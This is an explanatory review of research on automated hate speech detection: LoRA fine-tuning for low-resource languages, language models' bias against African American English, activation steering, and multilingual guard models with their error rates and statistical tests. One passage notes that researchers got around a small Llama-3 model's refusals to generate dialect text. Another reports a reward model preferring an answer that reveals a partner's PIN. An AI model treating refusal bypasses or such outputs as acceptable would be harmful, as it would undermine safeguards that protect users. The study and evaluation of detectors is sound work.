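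Many F1 scores were below 45%. The models' labels also depended on the persona in the prompt. GPT-3.5 changed its label for 31% of comments depending on whether the prompt described it as a journalist, but a small Qwen model changed fewer than 1% of its labels when the prompt switched between "female" and "not female". Most models gave explanations that closely resembled the students' explanations even when they chose the wrong label, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a label is right.

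The task was harder than deciding whether a post is hateful, because the labels overlap. Scores rose when Hasan and colleagues removed some of them, especially "offensive". Some examples are not hate speech in the usual sense, such as a demand to beat a man with shoes and throw him out of Bangladesh's cricket board. The models were all older, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The study is a good reason to check a model's labels against those of native speakers, but it is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

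### Light fine-tuning

Training every part of a large model takes a lot of computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additions to it. A language model stores much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers. One table might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. It trains only these two tables, which together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original table.

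In *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, Zubair, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested LoRA fine-tuning on Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters with no standard spelling. They used 72,771 comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech. The best of six models had an F1 score of 0.56 before fine-tuning and 0.94 after it.

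The improvement looks larger than it is because the starting point was weak. About 82% of the comments were harmless, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right 82% of the time, but none of the six models was right more than 74% of the time before training. A multilingual version of BERT was right 18% of the time, the same as if it had flagged everything. A fairer comparison is with an earlier set of conventional classifiers, which scored 0.86 on the same collection. The paper also gives two different scores for the Falcon model after training, 0.75 and 0.92, so its ranking of the models is unreliable.

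LoRA reduces the computation needed to fine-tune a model, but not the work of labelling data. Zubair and colleagues trained on about 44,000 labelled comments, far more than exist for most low-resource languages.

### Which route gained most

The Roman Urdu study reported the largest gain in F1, but the Nigerian study offers stronger evidence because it tested on a random sample of real tweets. Average precision on that sample was 4.3% for Perspective and 34% for the best local classifier. Most of the improvement came from the labels, since an ordinary English base model trained on the same labels reached 29.7%.

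Those labels were fairly cheap, because the training set had about 4,000 tweets, each judged by three people. The team needed eight times as many labelled tweets for testing, because hate is rare in a random sample. A platform could save money by testing on fewer posts, but it would then have little idea how much hate it was missing.

Borrowing labelled posts from a related language costs much less and can work almost as well, as it did from Urdu to Hindi, but a team still needs some labels in the target language to check whether the transfer worked. In the AfriHate tests, putting 20 examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's average by about nine points. This is the cheapest improvement of all for a team that can afford to run such a model on every post.

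Nkemelu and colleagues found that new hateful terms appear quickly on social media as political and social concerns change, so a platform would have to keep paying native speakers to label new posts.

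## Large language models judging dialect, 2024 to 2026

Prompted large language models also appear to be biased against African American English (AAE), even though they do not need the crowd-labelled tweets that passed bias on to earlier classifiers. In a 2026 experiment, 18 of 19 models labelled messages toxic more often in AAE than in standard English, by nine percentage points on average. It is less clear how often prompted models label harmless AAE posts as hate speech, because most studies have measured other things, such as toxicity, anger or opinions of the writer.

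### Opinions of the writer

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found a hidden prejudice against AAE in language models. They gave the models texts in AAE or standard English and asked about the writer without mentioning race. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), part of the study used 2,019 AAE tweets that crowd workers had rewritten in standard English. Both versions of a tweet have the same meaning, so a consistent difference in the answers suggests that the dialect caused it.

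Researchers tested 12 models, according to Live Science's *Common AI models believe racist stereotypes about African Americans*. Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* reported that the models produced words like "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" for texts in African American English (AAE). When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models gave positive answers such as "brilliant". Training had apparently curbed open racism without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

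A model that associates AAE with aggression might also be more likely to label AAE posts as abusive, although judging a writer negatively is different from labeling a post as hate speech.

### The same message in two dialects

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models from nine organizations about the text itself. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. For the toxicity test, Törnberg created 20 pairs of short messages expressing confrontation or frustration. Both messages in a pair had the same content, but one used features of African American English such as habitual "be", "ain't" and double negatives.

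Each model received ten messages at a time, in a random mix of the two dialects, and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether each was toxic. After 50 batches, it had judged each version of each message about 12 times. Törnberg also used these messages to ask about anger, and used 15 pairs of self-introductions to ask 14 other questions. The table gives the main results. A gap of +9.1 points means that if a model called, for example, 30% of the standard English messages toxic, it would call about 39% of the AAE versions toxic.

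| Question | Average gap, AAE minus standard English | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +9.1 points | 18 | Not reported |
| Angry | +15.3 points | 19 | 9 |
| Professional tone | -77.4 points | 19 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | -68.8 points | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable | -30.5 points | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | -17.9 points | 16 | 11 |
| Self-disciplined | -14.8 points | 16 | 9 |

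Törnberg does not say how many of the toxicity gaps are individually significant. Across all 16 questions, 121 of the 304 gaps were significant, and 81 of those were on the other six questions in the table. The remaining 40 were on toxicity and nine other questions, an average of four models per question, so the toxicity gap was probably significant in only a minority of the models.

The agreement between models is stronger evidence. If each model were independent and equally likely to lean either way, at least 18 of 19 would lean against AAE less than once in 10,000 tries. However, the models are not independent. Eight come from OpenAI, and all 19 judged the same 20 messages, so a few badly matched pairs could have tilted most of them in the same direction.

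Vocabulary explained much of the gap in the 2019 classifiers, but it can hardly explain this one, because almost all the differences between the two versions of a message are in grammar and spelling. Harris and colleagues found that grammar had little effect on an older classifier, but language models may be more sensitive to it because they learn far more about how people write.

The result has several limits as evidence about moderation:

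- Törnberg constructed the sentences and reports no check by AAE speakers, so some may sound unnatural.
- The messages were already confrontational. The gap could be different for friendly posts, which are the ones a platform most needs to leave alone.
- Nobody judged how toxic the messages really were. Some of the extra flags on AAE may be correct, in which case the models were too lenient towards standard English.
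- The question was about toxicity, not hate speech. A model asked whether an angry message attacks a protected group might answer "no" in both dialects.
- Törnberg ran the tests between January and March 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

Mixing the dialects in one batch may also have widened the gap Törnberg found. Kondapally (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models rate matched tweets on 12 traits and found more bias when the models compared the two dialects directly. A platform that sends posts to a model one at a time might therefore see a smaller gap.

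Real posts provide some support for the result on anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion detectors on tweets from Los Angeles. The best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE tweets and joy less often. GPT-4o-mini was roughly four times as likely to miss joy in AAE as in general American English.

### Names and dialect

In a separate experiment, Törnberg kept the text in standard English and changed only the writer's name. Names associated with Black Americans made the models 3.1 points more likely to call someone hireable than names associated with white Americans, whereas AAE made them 30.5 points less likely. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected for names, perhaps too much, because discrimination by name is easy for auditors to spot, and that bias against dialect has survived because dialect is a less obvious sign of race.

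A moderation team could make the same mistake if it checks a model by swapping people's names or the names of protected groups, as the HateCheck suites do. The model could pass and still penalize people who write in AAE.

### Tests on hate speech data

*Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Okpala and Cheng, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Okpala and Cheng had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained a classifier on the labels for each. The classifiers put tweets in AAE into classes such as hate, abuse or racism more often than tweets in standard English. They also wrongly flagged AAE tweets at a higher rate, so replacing crowd workers with language models had not removed the bias from the labels.

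Okpala and Cheng also tried mentioning dialect in the prompt, which increased the rate at which AAE tweets were assigned to the negative classes. Mentioning dialect had made crowd workers more lenient in the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, but their instructions also explained how minorities use certain words. Without that explanation, mentioning the dialect might only activate the stereotype in a model.

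The false-flagging rates are for classifiers trained on the models' labels, and training can add errors. A platform that prompts a model to judge each post directly might get different results. No published test appears to measure how often current prompted models label AAE posts as hate speech when AAE speakers have judged those posts harmless.

*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) tested how often three large language models and one smaller model changed their hate speech labels when the text indicated the speaker's identity. Some versions of the text named the identity explicitly ("The [ethnicity] person said"), and others were rewritten in a dialect. Dialect changed more labels than naming the identity did, and larger models changed their labels less often.

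These changes could be from harmless to hateful or the reverse, so a high count does not show that a model over-flags a dialect. Rewriting the text in dialect may also have altered its meaning. The preprint *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that a small Llama-3 model wrote the dialect versions, and that the researchers first had to get around its refusals to produce such content.

### Sixty language varieties

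In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) extended the comparison to 60 varieties in ten groups of related languages and dialects. They started with English statements that people had scored for toxicity from 1 to 5. Software converted these into ten English dialects, including AAE, and machine translation produced most of the other versions. Five models then scored the statements on the same scale.

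GPT-4.1 had a dialect consistency of 90.8%, meaning that its scores for the dialect and standard versions of a statement typically differed by about 0.4 points. It was the most consistent of the five models but agreed least with people, typically missing their scores by about 1.7 points. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, since a model could be perfectly consistent by giving every statement a 3.

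An earlier version of the study gives separate results for AAE. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) sorted the scores into three levels of toxicity and counted how often each model chose the same level as the human raters. The table shows results for two of the three models they tested.

| English variety | Aya 23 | NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| Chicano | 60.8% | 61.6% |
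| Australian | 60.8% | 58.7% |
| Nigerian | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| Colloquial Singapore | 59.1% | 58.3% |
| Irish | 59.0% | 60.7% |
| Appalachian | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Southeast American enclave | 58.1% | 58.5% |
| Indian | 57.9% | 58.9% |
| Hong Kong | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| African American | 57.1% | 59.4% |

Both models were 4.1 points less accurate on AAE than on standard English. They were also less accurate on every other dialect than on standard English, and NeMo did worse on five of those dialects, including Australian English, than on AAE. Prejudice against Black speakers therefore cannot explain all of the losses. Some may come from any departure from standard English, or from awkward sentences that the conversion software produced. The figures do not show whether the models rated AAE statements as too toxic or not toxic enough.

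The losses were larger in some other languages. NeMo's accuracy was 53.7% in standard Finnish but between 36.9% and 43.9% in 23 Finnish dialects. In Latvian, it fell from 53.0% to 39.0% for the East Latvian variety. Aya 23 lost at most three points in the Finnish dialects, but its accuracy in standard Finnish was only 45.6%. Only the Dhaka Bengali versions came from a real speaker, so the Finnish and Latvian results need checking on posts that people actually wrote.

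### How a model could learn the bias without hate speech labels

One possible source is the text used to train base models. AAE is rare in that text, and Deas and colleagues found that much of what does appear poorly represents how its speakers write. In the C4 collection, they found hip hop lyrics, posts by corporate social media accounts and passages that seemed to come from people imitating AAE. C4's makers had removed pages containing "bad" words, which cut the share of AAE documents from 0.11% to 0.07% and changed which grammatical features were most common.

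Native speakers' judgements suggested that more than a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 could reinforce harmful stereotypes or were otherwise unsuitable for a language model to produce. This figure is rough, because the three judges agreed no better than chance on which texts were stereotypical. A model whose AAE training data consists mainly of lyrics and caricatures could learn to associate the dialect's grammar with aggression, even without training on tweets labelled as hate speech.

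Another possible source is the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during later training. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people, or sometimes other models, have marked the better one. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives lower scores to AAE, the language model may learn to treat AAE as bad writing.

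Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in AAE. On average, the models picked the better answer four percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. For example, one model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

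The evidence that reward models score standard English higher than AAE is mixed. All 17 models gave higher scores to the standard versions of the answers than to the machine-made AAE versions. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models scored AAE significantly higher, six scored standard English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The machine-made versions may have scored lower because they contained unnatural sentences. The comparison is imperfect because Mire and colleagues had to score the human-written texts without a prompt.

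The case for training text as the source of the bias is stronger than the case for reward models. Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice against AAE in models including GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which were trained without reward models. Reward models could still strengthen the bias or fail to correct it. None of these studies traced a model's toxicity judgements to either source, which would require testing the same model at several stages of training.

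### Steering a model's activations

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a way to reduce dialect bias by changing a language model's activations while it runs. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every word or part of a word in a text. The team tested the method on six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

They began with 17,479 AAE tweets from the 2016 collection by Blodgett and colleagues and had a Gemini model translate them into standard English. In a check of 2,000 examples, three native AAE speakers all gave the same judgement on whether the meaning had survived in 91.3% of cases. The team then took three steps:

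1. They ran 7,000 pairs through each model and calculated the average difference between the activations for AAE and for standard English. This gave a "dialect direction" for each layer.
2. They scrambled the AAE features in other tweets and restored the original activations at one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where this did most to make the model favour AAE after an AAE text.
3. When the model processed a new text, they added the dialect direction to its activations in those four layers:

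new activations = old activations + strength × layer weight × dialect direction

The model itself needs no further training. The team measured how often the model gave both versions of a tweet the same sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral). They also gave it the first half of an AAE tweet and asked it to choose between an AAE ending and a standard English one. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six models had preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

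| Model | Same sentiment label, before | Same sentiment label, after | AAE ending chosen, before | AAE ending chosen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 86% | 39.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 73% | 77% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 79% | 86% | 29.5% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 63% | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 80% | 85% | 42.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 65% | 41.3% | 65.4% |

Steering improved both measures for every model, and by more than either LoRA fine-tuning or a prompt telling the models to treat the two dialects as equivalent. It changed scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests by at most 2.5 points. The main side effect was that Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting standard English text.

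The method did not remove the bias. After steering, the models still gave different sentiment labels to 14% to 37% of the pairs. Not all of these differences are dialect bias, since translation can change a tweet's tone, and before steering some models often gave different labels even to two AAE versions of the same tweet.

The team also did not test steering on toxicity or hate speech. Steering pushes activations towards those for AAE. If a model associates AAE with abuse, this might make it flag more posts in both dialects. Its labels would then be more consistent across the two dialects, but more of them would be wrong. A platform would need to measure false flags and missed hate separately before using the method.

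As an alternative, Kondapally fine-tuned models to give the same trait ratings to both versions of a tweet, which reduced bias in the ratings. A similar approach for moderation would need matched posts with correct hate speech labels, preferably from AAE speakers. Without those labels, a model could meet the training objective by flagging both versions of a harmless post. Steering also requires access to a model's internal activations, so a platform that rents a closed model such as GPT-5 could not use it without the developer's help.

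## Guard models compared in eleven languages, 2024 to 2026

Developers of guard models, which judge whether a text is safe, now list far more languages than the Perspective API supports. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects. In October 2026, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard on hateful sentences and harmless look-alikes. The larger models distinguished hateful from harmless sentences fairly well in nine languages, but barely better than chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The researchers argue that false flags and missed hate both occur because detectors judge a message's words and not what it does, but a shortage of suitable training data better explains some of their results.

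### What the guard models learned from

For *PolyGuard* (2025), Kumar, Jain and colleagues trained a model on 1.91 million samples, each containing a request to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer. They made 1.47 million of these (77%) by machine-translating WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset from 2024. The other 430,000 came from real conversations with chatbots in several languages.

Kumar and colleagues labelled the WildGuardMix samples in English and copied each label to the translations. Three people then rated the translation of each of 50 samples per language. The average score was 81 out of 100, and Hindi scored highest at 85. The raters' majority judgement of whether a sample was harmful also rarely differed between the English version and the translation. But translated data mostly contains harms first expressed in English, so it is unlikely to include an insult used only in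 Cairo. The team did not extend PolyGuard to low-resource languages because they had no models that could translate into them well enough.

Qwen3Guard comes from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes 1.19 million training samples, some written by people and some by language models. Chinese made up 26.6% of them, English 21.9% and Arabic 4.7%. Hindi is not listed separately, so any Hindi samples must be among the "other" languages, which together made up 5.6%. The team machine-translated material into 15 further languages but did not publish what share of the samples were translations. Chinese and English make up nearly half the data, so translations are probably no more than about half. In most of the 119 languages, the guard model has to rely on what its base model learned from ordinary text.

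Zhao and colleagues tried to stop the model from reacting to single words by generating pairs of similar requests, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This pair teaches a model that "make" is harmless, but the model can still tell the two apart by the word "bomb". A harder pair would keep the alarming word and change the meaning. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another guard model, finds that many synthetic safety datasets have too few harmless examples that contain alarming words, and that guard models that rely on keywords block harmless users.

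### The argument for a single cause

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston start from two problems that researchers usually study separately, false flags in some dialects and missed hate in languages with little data. They argue that a detector that classifies text by its words will cause both. It flags a reclaimed slur because the word resembles abuse, and misses an attack whose words it has never learned.

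The researchers propose instead judging a message by what it does, such as threatening someone or cutting them off from friends. They give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is a typical step in grooming when an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless when an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. Only the sender and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two cases. People threaten and isolate others in every language, though in different words, so the researchers expect a detector that recognizes these acts to work more evenly across languages.

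They also argue that a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the best-documented dialect penalty affects African American English (AAE), a variety of the language with the most data. Deas and colleagues' finding that AAE is rare in the text used to train base models weakens this argument, since a detector can be trained on a great deal of English but very little AAE.

### Five systems and a human standard

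Sabadin and colleagues selected two kinds of cases from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, which native speakers had written or checked. The first is harmless text that resembles hate, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." These cases, 882 to 973 per language, include objections to hate, denials, friendly mentions of protected groups and, in English, reclaimed slurs. The second is implicit hate, meaning hateful statements that contain no slur, profanity or open insult, with 138 to 145 cases per language.

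The researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences. Many of the harmless ones contain alarming words and the hateful ones do not, so a detector that relies on such words gets both wrong. The researchers left out openly hateful cases, which are easier to catch, so the results do not show how the systems handle hate speech in general.

They tested five systems:

- a word list called HurtLex, which its makers built largely by translating an Italian list;
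- an open toxicity classifier, trained on 14 languages that include eight of the 11 tested;
- the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters;
- the largest Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion;
- a version of PolyGuard with 7 billion.

Qwen3Guard can answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and the researchers counted only "unsafe" as a flag. If they had counted "controversial" too, the small model would have flagged at least 78% of the harmless cases in ten of the languages.

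Their main measure is AUC, the chance that a random hateful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose a detector gives two hateful sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The hateful sentence scores higher in five of the six possible hateful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC does not depend on the threshold, and when it is close to 0.5, the value for random guessing, no threshold will separate hateful from harmless cases well.

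People who label posts answer yes or no rather than giving a score, so the researchers measured their performance with balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of hateful posts a person labels hateful and the share of harmless posts they label harmless. Someone who labels 90% of hateful posts and 80% of harmless posts correctly has a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The measure is comparable to AUC because, for yes-or-no answers, the two are equal if ties count as half.

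The standard was the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had checked the same cases when the test suites were built. A system fell short in a language if its balanced accuracy was lower than the native speakers' and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

### Results in eleven languages

The table gives each system's AUC, except for the word list, which produces no scores and therefore has a balanced accuracy.

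| Language | Annotators | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard, large | Qwen3Guard, small | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
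| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Of the 55 pairings of five systems with 11 languages, 51 fell short of the human annotators. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the human standard was unusually low because annotators had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch. The English standard is unusually high because HateCheck includes only cases where most annotators agreed with the intended label. Excluding English, 46 of 50 pairings fell short.

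The larger guard models were much better than the small one overall, but not in Arabic or Hindi. The average AUC across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models. In Arabic it rose from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. A company that chose a larger model for its better average would therefore get a wider gap between these two languages and the rest.

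The error rates of the two larger models show what these scores mean in practice.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard, implicit hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Italian | 26.1% | 11.4% | 59.1% | 1.4% |
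| Dutch | 25.1% | 10.0% | 58.9% | 2.1% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Portuguese | 25.6% | 12.3% | 63.6% | 3.6% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic cases, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of the implicit hate. The researchers consider this the clearest example of one community suffering both errors. Changing the threshold would not help much, because PolyGuard flagged 84% of the hateful Arabic cases, only 15 percentage points more than the harmless ones. In English the difference was nearly 39 points.

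The Hindi results show that a false-flagging rate can mislead on its own. The word list and all three guard models flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, but the word list did so only because it matched nothing. Röttger and colleagues wrote the Hindi cases in Latin letters, while the list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so its false-flagging rate was 0% and it missed all the hate.

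The toxicity classifier missed 18.6% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless cases. Its AUC was 0.64, well below the annotators' 0.92.

The classifier's errors in other languages depended heavily on its threshold, which was 0.5 in every language. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It missed 54.3% of the implicit hate in French and 24.6% in Portuguese, but it flagged more harmless cases in Portuguese than in French.

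### How large a gap chance produces

Some differences between languages are luck. Suppose a detector makes mistakes on exactly 10% of all posts in each of ten languages, and researchers test it on 100 posts per language. They should find about ten mistakes in each, but they might find six in one and 15 in another. The standard deviation of the measured rate is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

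Among ten such results, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart. The expected gap is therefore 3.08 × 3, or 9.2 points, even though the detector's true error rate is the same in all ten languages. Sabadin and colleagues got the same figure by simulation. The next table gives their expected gaps, in percentage points, for other numbers of languages and cases, all at a true error rate of 10%.

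| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Sampling error alone can produce a gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. This gap grows with the number of languages compared, because each one is another chance of an extreme result. Quadrupling the number of test cases per language only halves the gap.

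Lum, Zhang and Bower had already shown in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) that many common measures of differences between groups are statistically biased. On one real dataset, differences that had looked significant were no longer significant once they corrected for this bias. They proposed a corrected estimate of how much performance varies across all groups, rather than only between the two most extreme ones.

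Bootstrapping, or repeated random sampling from the data, does not solve the problem. The gap between the best and the worst language cannot be negative, so in the simulations the 95% bootstrap interval never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval included it in only 64% to 76% of runs.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead:

1. Measure the gap between the best and the worst language.
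2. Pool the results from all languages and deal them out again at random, so that each language keeps its original number of cases.
3. Measure the gap in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The average shuffled gap is the one to expect if the language makes no difference.
5. Count how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, and a small one means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

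HateCheck cases built from the same template tend to fail together, so the researchers shuffled whole templates rather than single cases. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, which makes the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be if the cases were independent.

| System | Gap in missed hate | Expected by chance | Gap in false flags | Expected by chance |
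|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 45.7 | 19.7 | 52.7 | 8.5 |
| Classifier | 35.7 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 57.1 | 22.7 | 9.9 (without Hindi) | 11.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 68.6 | 23.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| PolyGuard | 39.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.6 |

Every gap in missed hate was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.03 for the classifier and p < 0.001 for the rest). Chance could explain the guard models' gaps in false flags, except for the small model's low rate in Hindi.

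The evidence that PolyGuard wrongly flags harmless cases more often in Arabic is weak. It flagged them most often in Arabic and least often in Hindi, but the 12.3-point gap is about what chance would produce. The test compares only the two extremes, so a direct comparison of Arabic with the other languages might still find a difference. There is stronger evidence that PolyGuard misses more hate in Arabic. With Hindi excluded, its miss rate was 15.1 points higher in Arabic than in English, against a gap of 8.4 expected by chance (p = 0.003). PolyGuard therefore protects Arabic speakers less than most others.

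Future tests will need more cases to detect smaller differences. If a model's error rate is 10% in one language, researchers need about 200 independent cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting an error rate 10 points higher in another, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

### Requests to a chatbot and posts about people

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard are designed to check conversations with chatbots, not to moderate social media. Sabadin and colleagues entered every test sentence as if a user had typed it to a chatbot, and they acknowledge that this is outside the models' intended task.

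Some of the false flags may be correct under the models' own rules. Qwen3Guard's policy covers requests that "raise potentially harmful topics", and it puts hate speech in the same category as insults and offensive language. Someone who quotes a hateful remark to condemn it raises such a topic. The small Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of these objections, which would be a serious failure in a social media filter but may be tolerable when screening messages to a chatbot.

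Guard models can also correctly classify harmless prompts that contain an alarming word when the task resembles their training. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) presents a small model with an F1 score of 92.9 on XSTest, a set of English prompts that includes harmless ones such as "how to kill a Python process?" Guard models therefore don't have to rely on alarming words. Their reliance may depend on whether the training data includes enough of the right kind of harmless prompts that look harmful.

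The task mismatch cannot explain the differences between languages, though, because the models performed the same unfamiliar task in all 11 and did much worse in two.

### Words or missing data

The English results are the best evidence that detectors rely too much on individual words. English has the most training data, yet PolyGuard flagged 60.7% of the harmless English cases, and its AUC was 12 points below the annotators'. More English data of the same kind would probably not close that gap.

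In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on identical requests written in Bangla (Bengali) script and in Latin letters. PolyGuard missed 32.7% of the unsafe requests in Bangla script and 60.4% in Latin letters. For IndicGuard, a guard model for Indian languages, the miss rate rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. Llama Guard 3 did not follow this pattern, but it missed more than half of the unsafe requests in both scripts.

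The team then trained a small classifier on different versions of the same requests. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for four levels of harm.

| Training data | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 39.4 |
| Latin letters only | 44.7 | 80.2 |
| Both, plus Bangla mixed with other languages | 87.8 | 84.4 |

The training runs used the same base model, requests and labels, and differed only in the written form of the data. Adding text in Latin letters more than doubled the classifier's score on such text, and this did not require teaching it to judge what a message does.

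The high scores warrant some caution. Software converted the requests to Latin letters, so they lack the irregular spelling of real users. Most of the safe requests were customer complaints built from templates, which are easy to recognize. But these weaknesses affect all three versions of the classifier, so they are unlikely to explain the large differences between them. The requests were also mostly for harmful help, such as committing a crime, and only a small share involved hate speech.

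The Qwen family, on which all three guard models in the 11-language test are based, shows signs of the same shortage. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B, on writing Indian languages in Latin letters. In Telugu and Kannada it often answered in English or repeated itself until it ran out of space, which the paper attributes to a shortage of romanised training text. Because the three guard models share a base family, their results are not independent evidence. Their shared weakness in Arabic and Hindi could come from the Qwen base models, and guard models built on another family might not have it.

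The result for Arabic is harder to explain by the amount of safety data. Arabic made up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training samples, more than German, French, Spanish, Portuguese or Italian, and the large model had an AUC of at least 0.78 in each of those five languages. The model also reached 0.84 in Dutch and 0.77 in Polish, which were at most a small part of the "other" languages in the training data.

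Arabic scores can also be much higher on a different test. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the large Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 88.4 in Arabic and 92.1 in English when "controversial" counted as a flag. When only "unsafe" counted, as in the 11-language test, the scores were 43.5 and 74.8. The Arabic problem is therefore partly that the model labels toxic text "controversial" instead of "unsafe". But this affects where the threshold falls, not how the texts are ranked, so it should not by itself produce an AUC of 0.59.

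A dialect mismatch is one possible explanation. The test cases are in Egyptian Arabic, whereas machine translation from English usually produces Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Qwen lists Egyptian among the varieties its base models support, but the list does not show how much Egyptian text was in their training data. The test sentences could also be the problem, since native speakers adapted them separately for each language. The cases are at least clear to people, as Arabic annotators had a balanced accuracy of 0.86.

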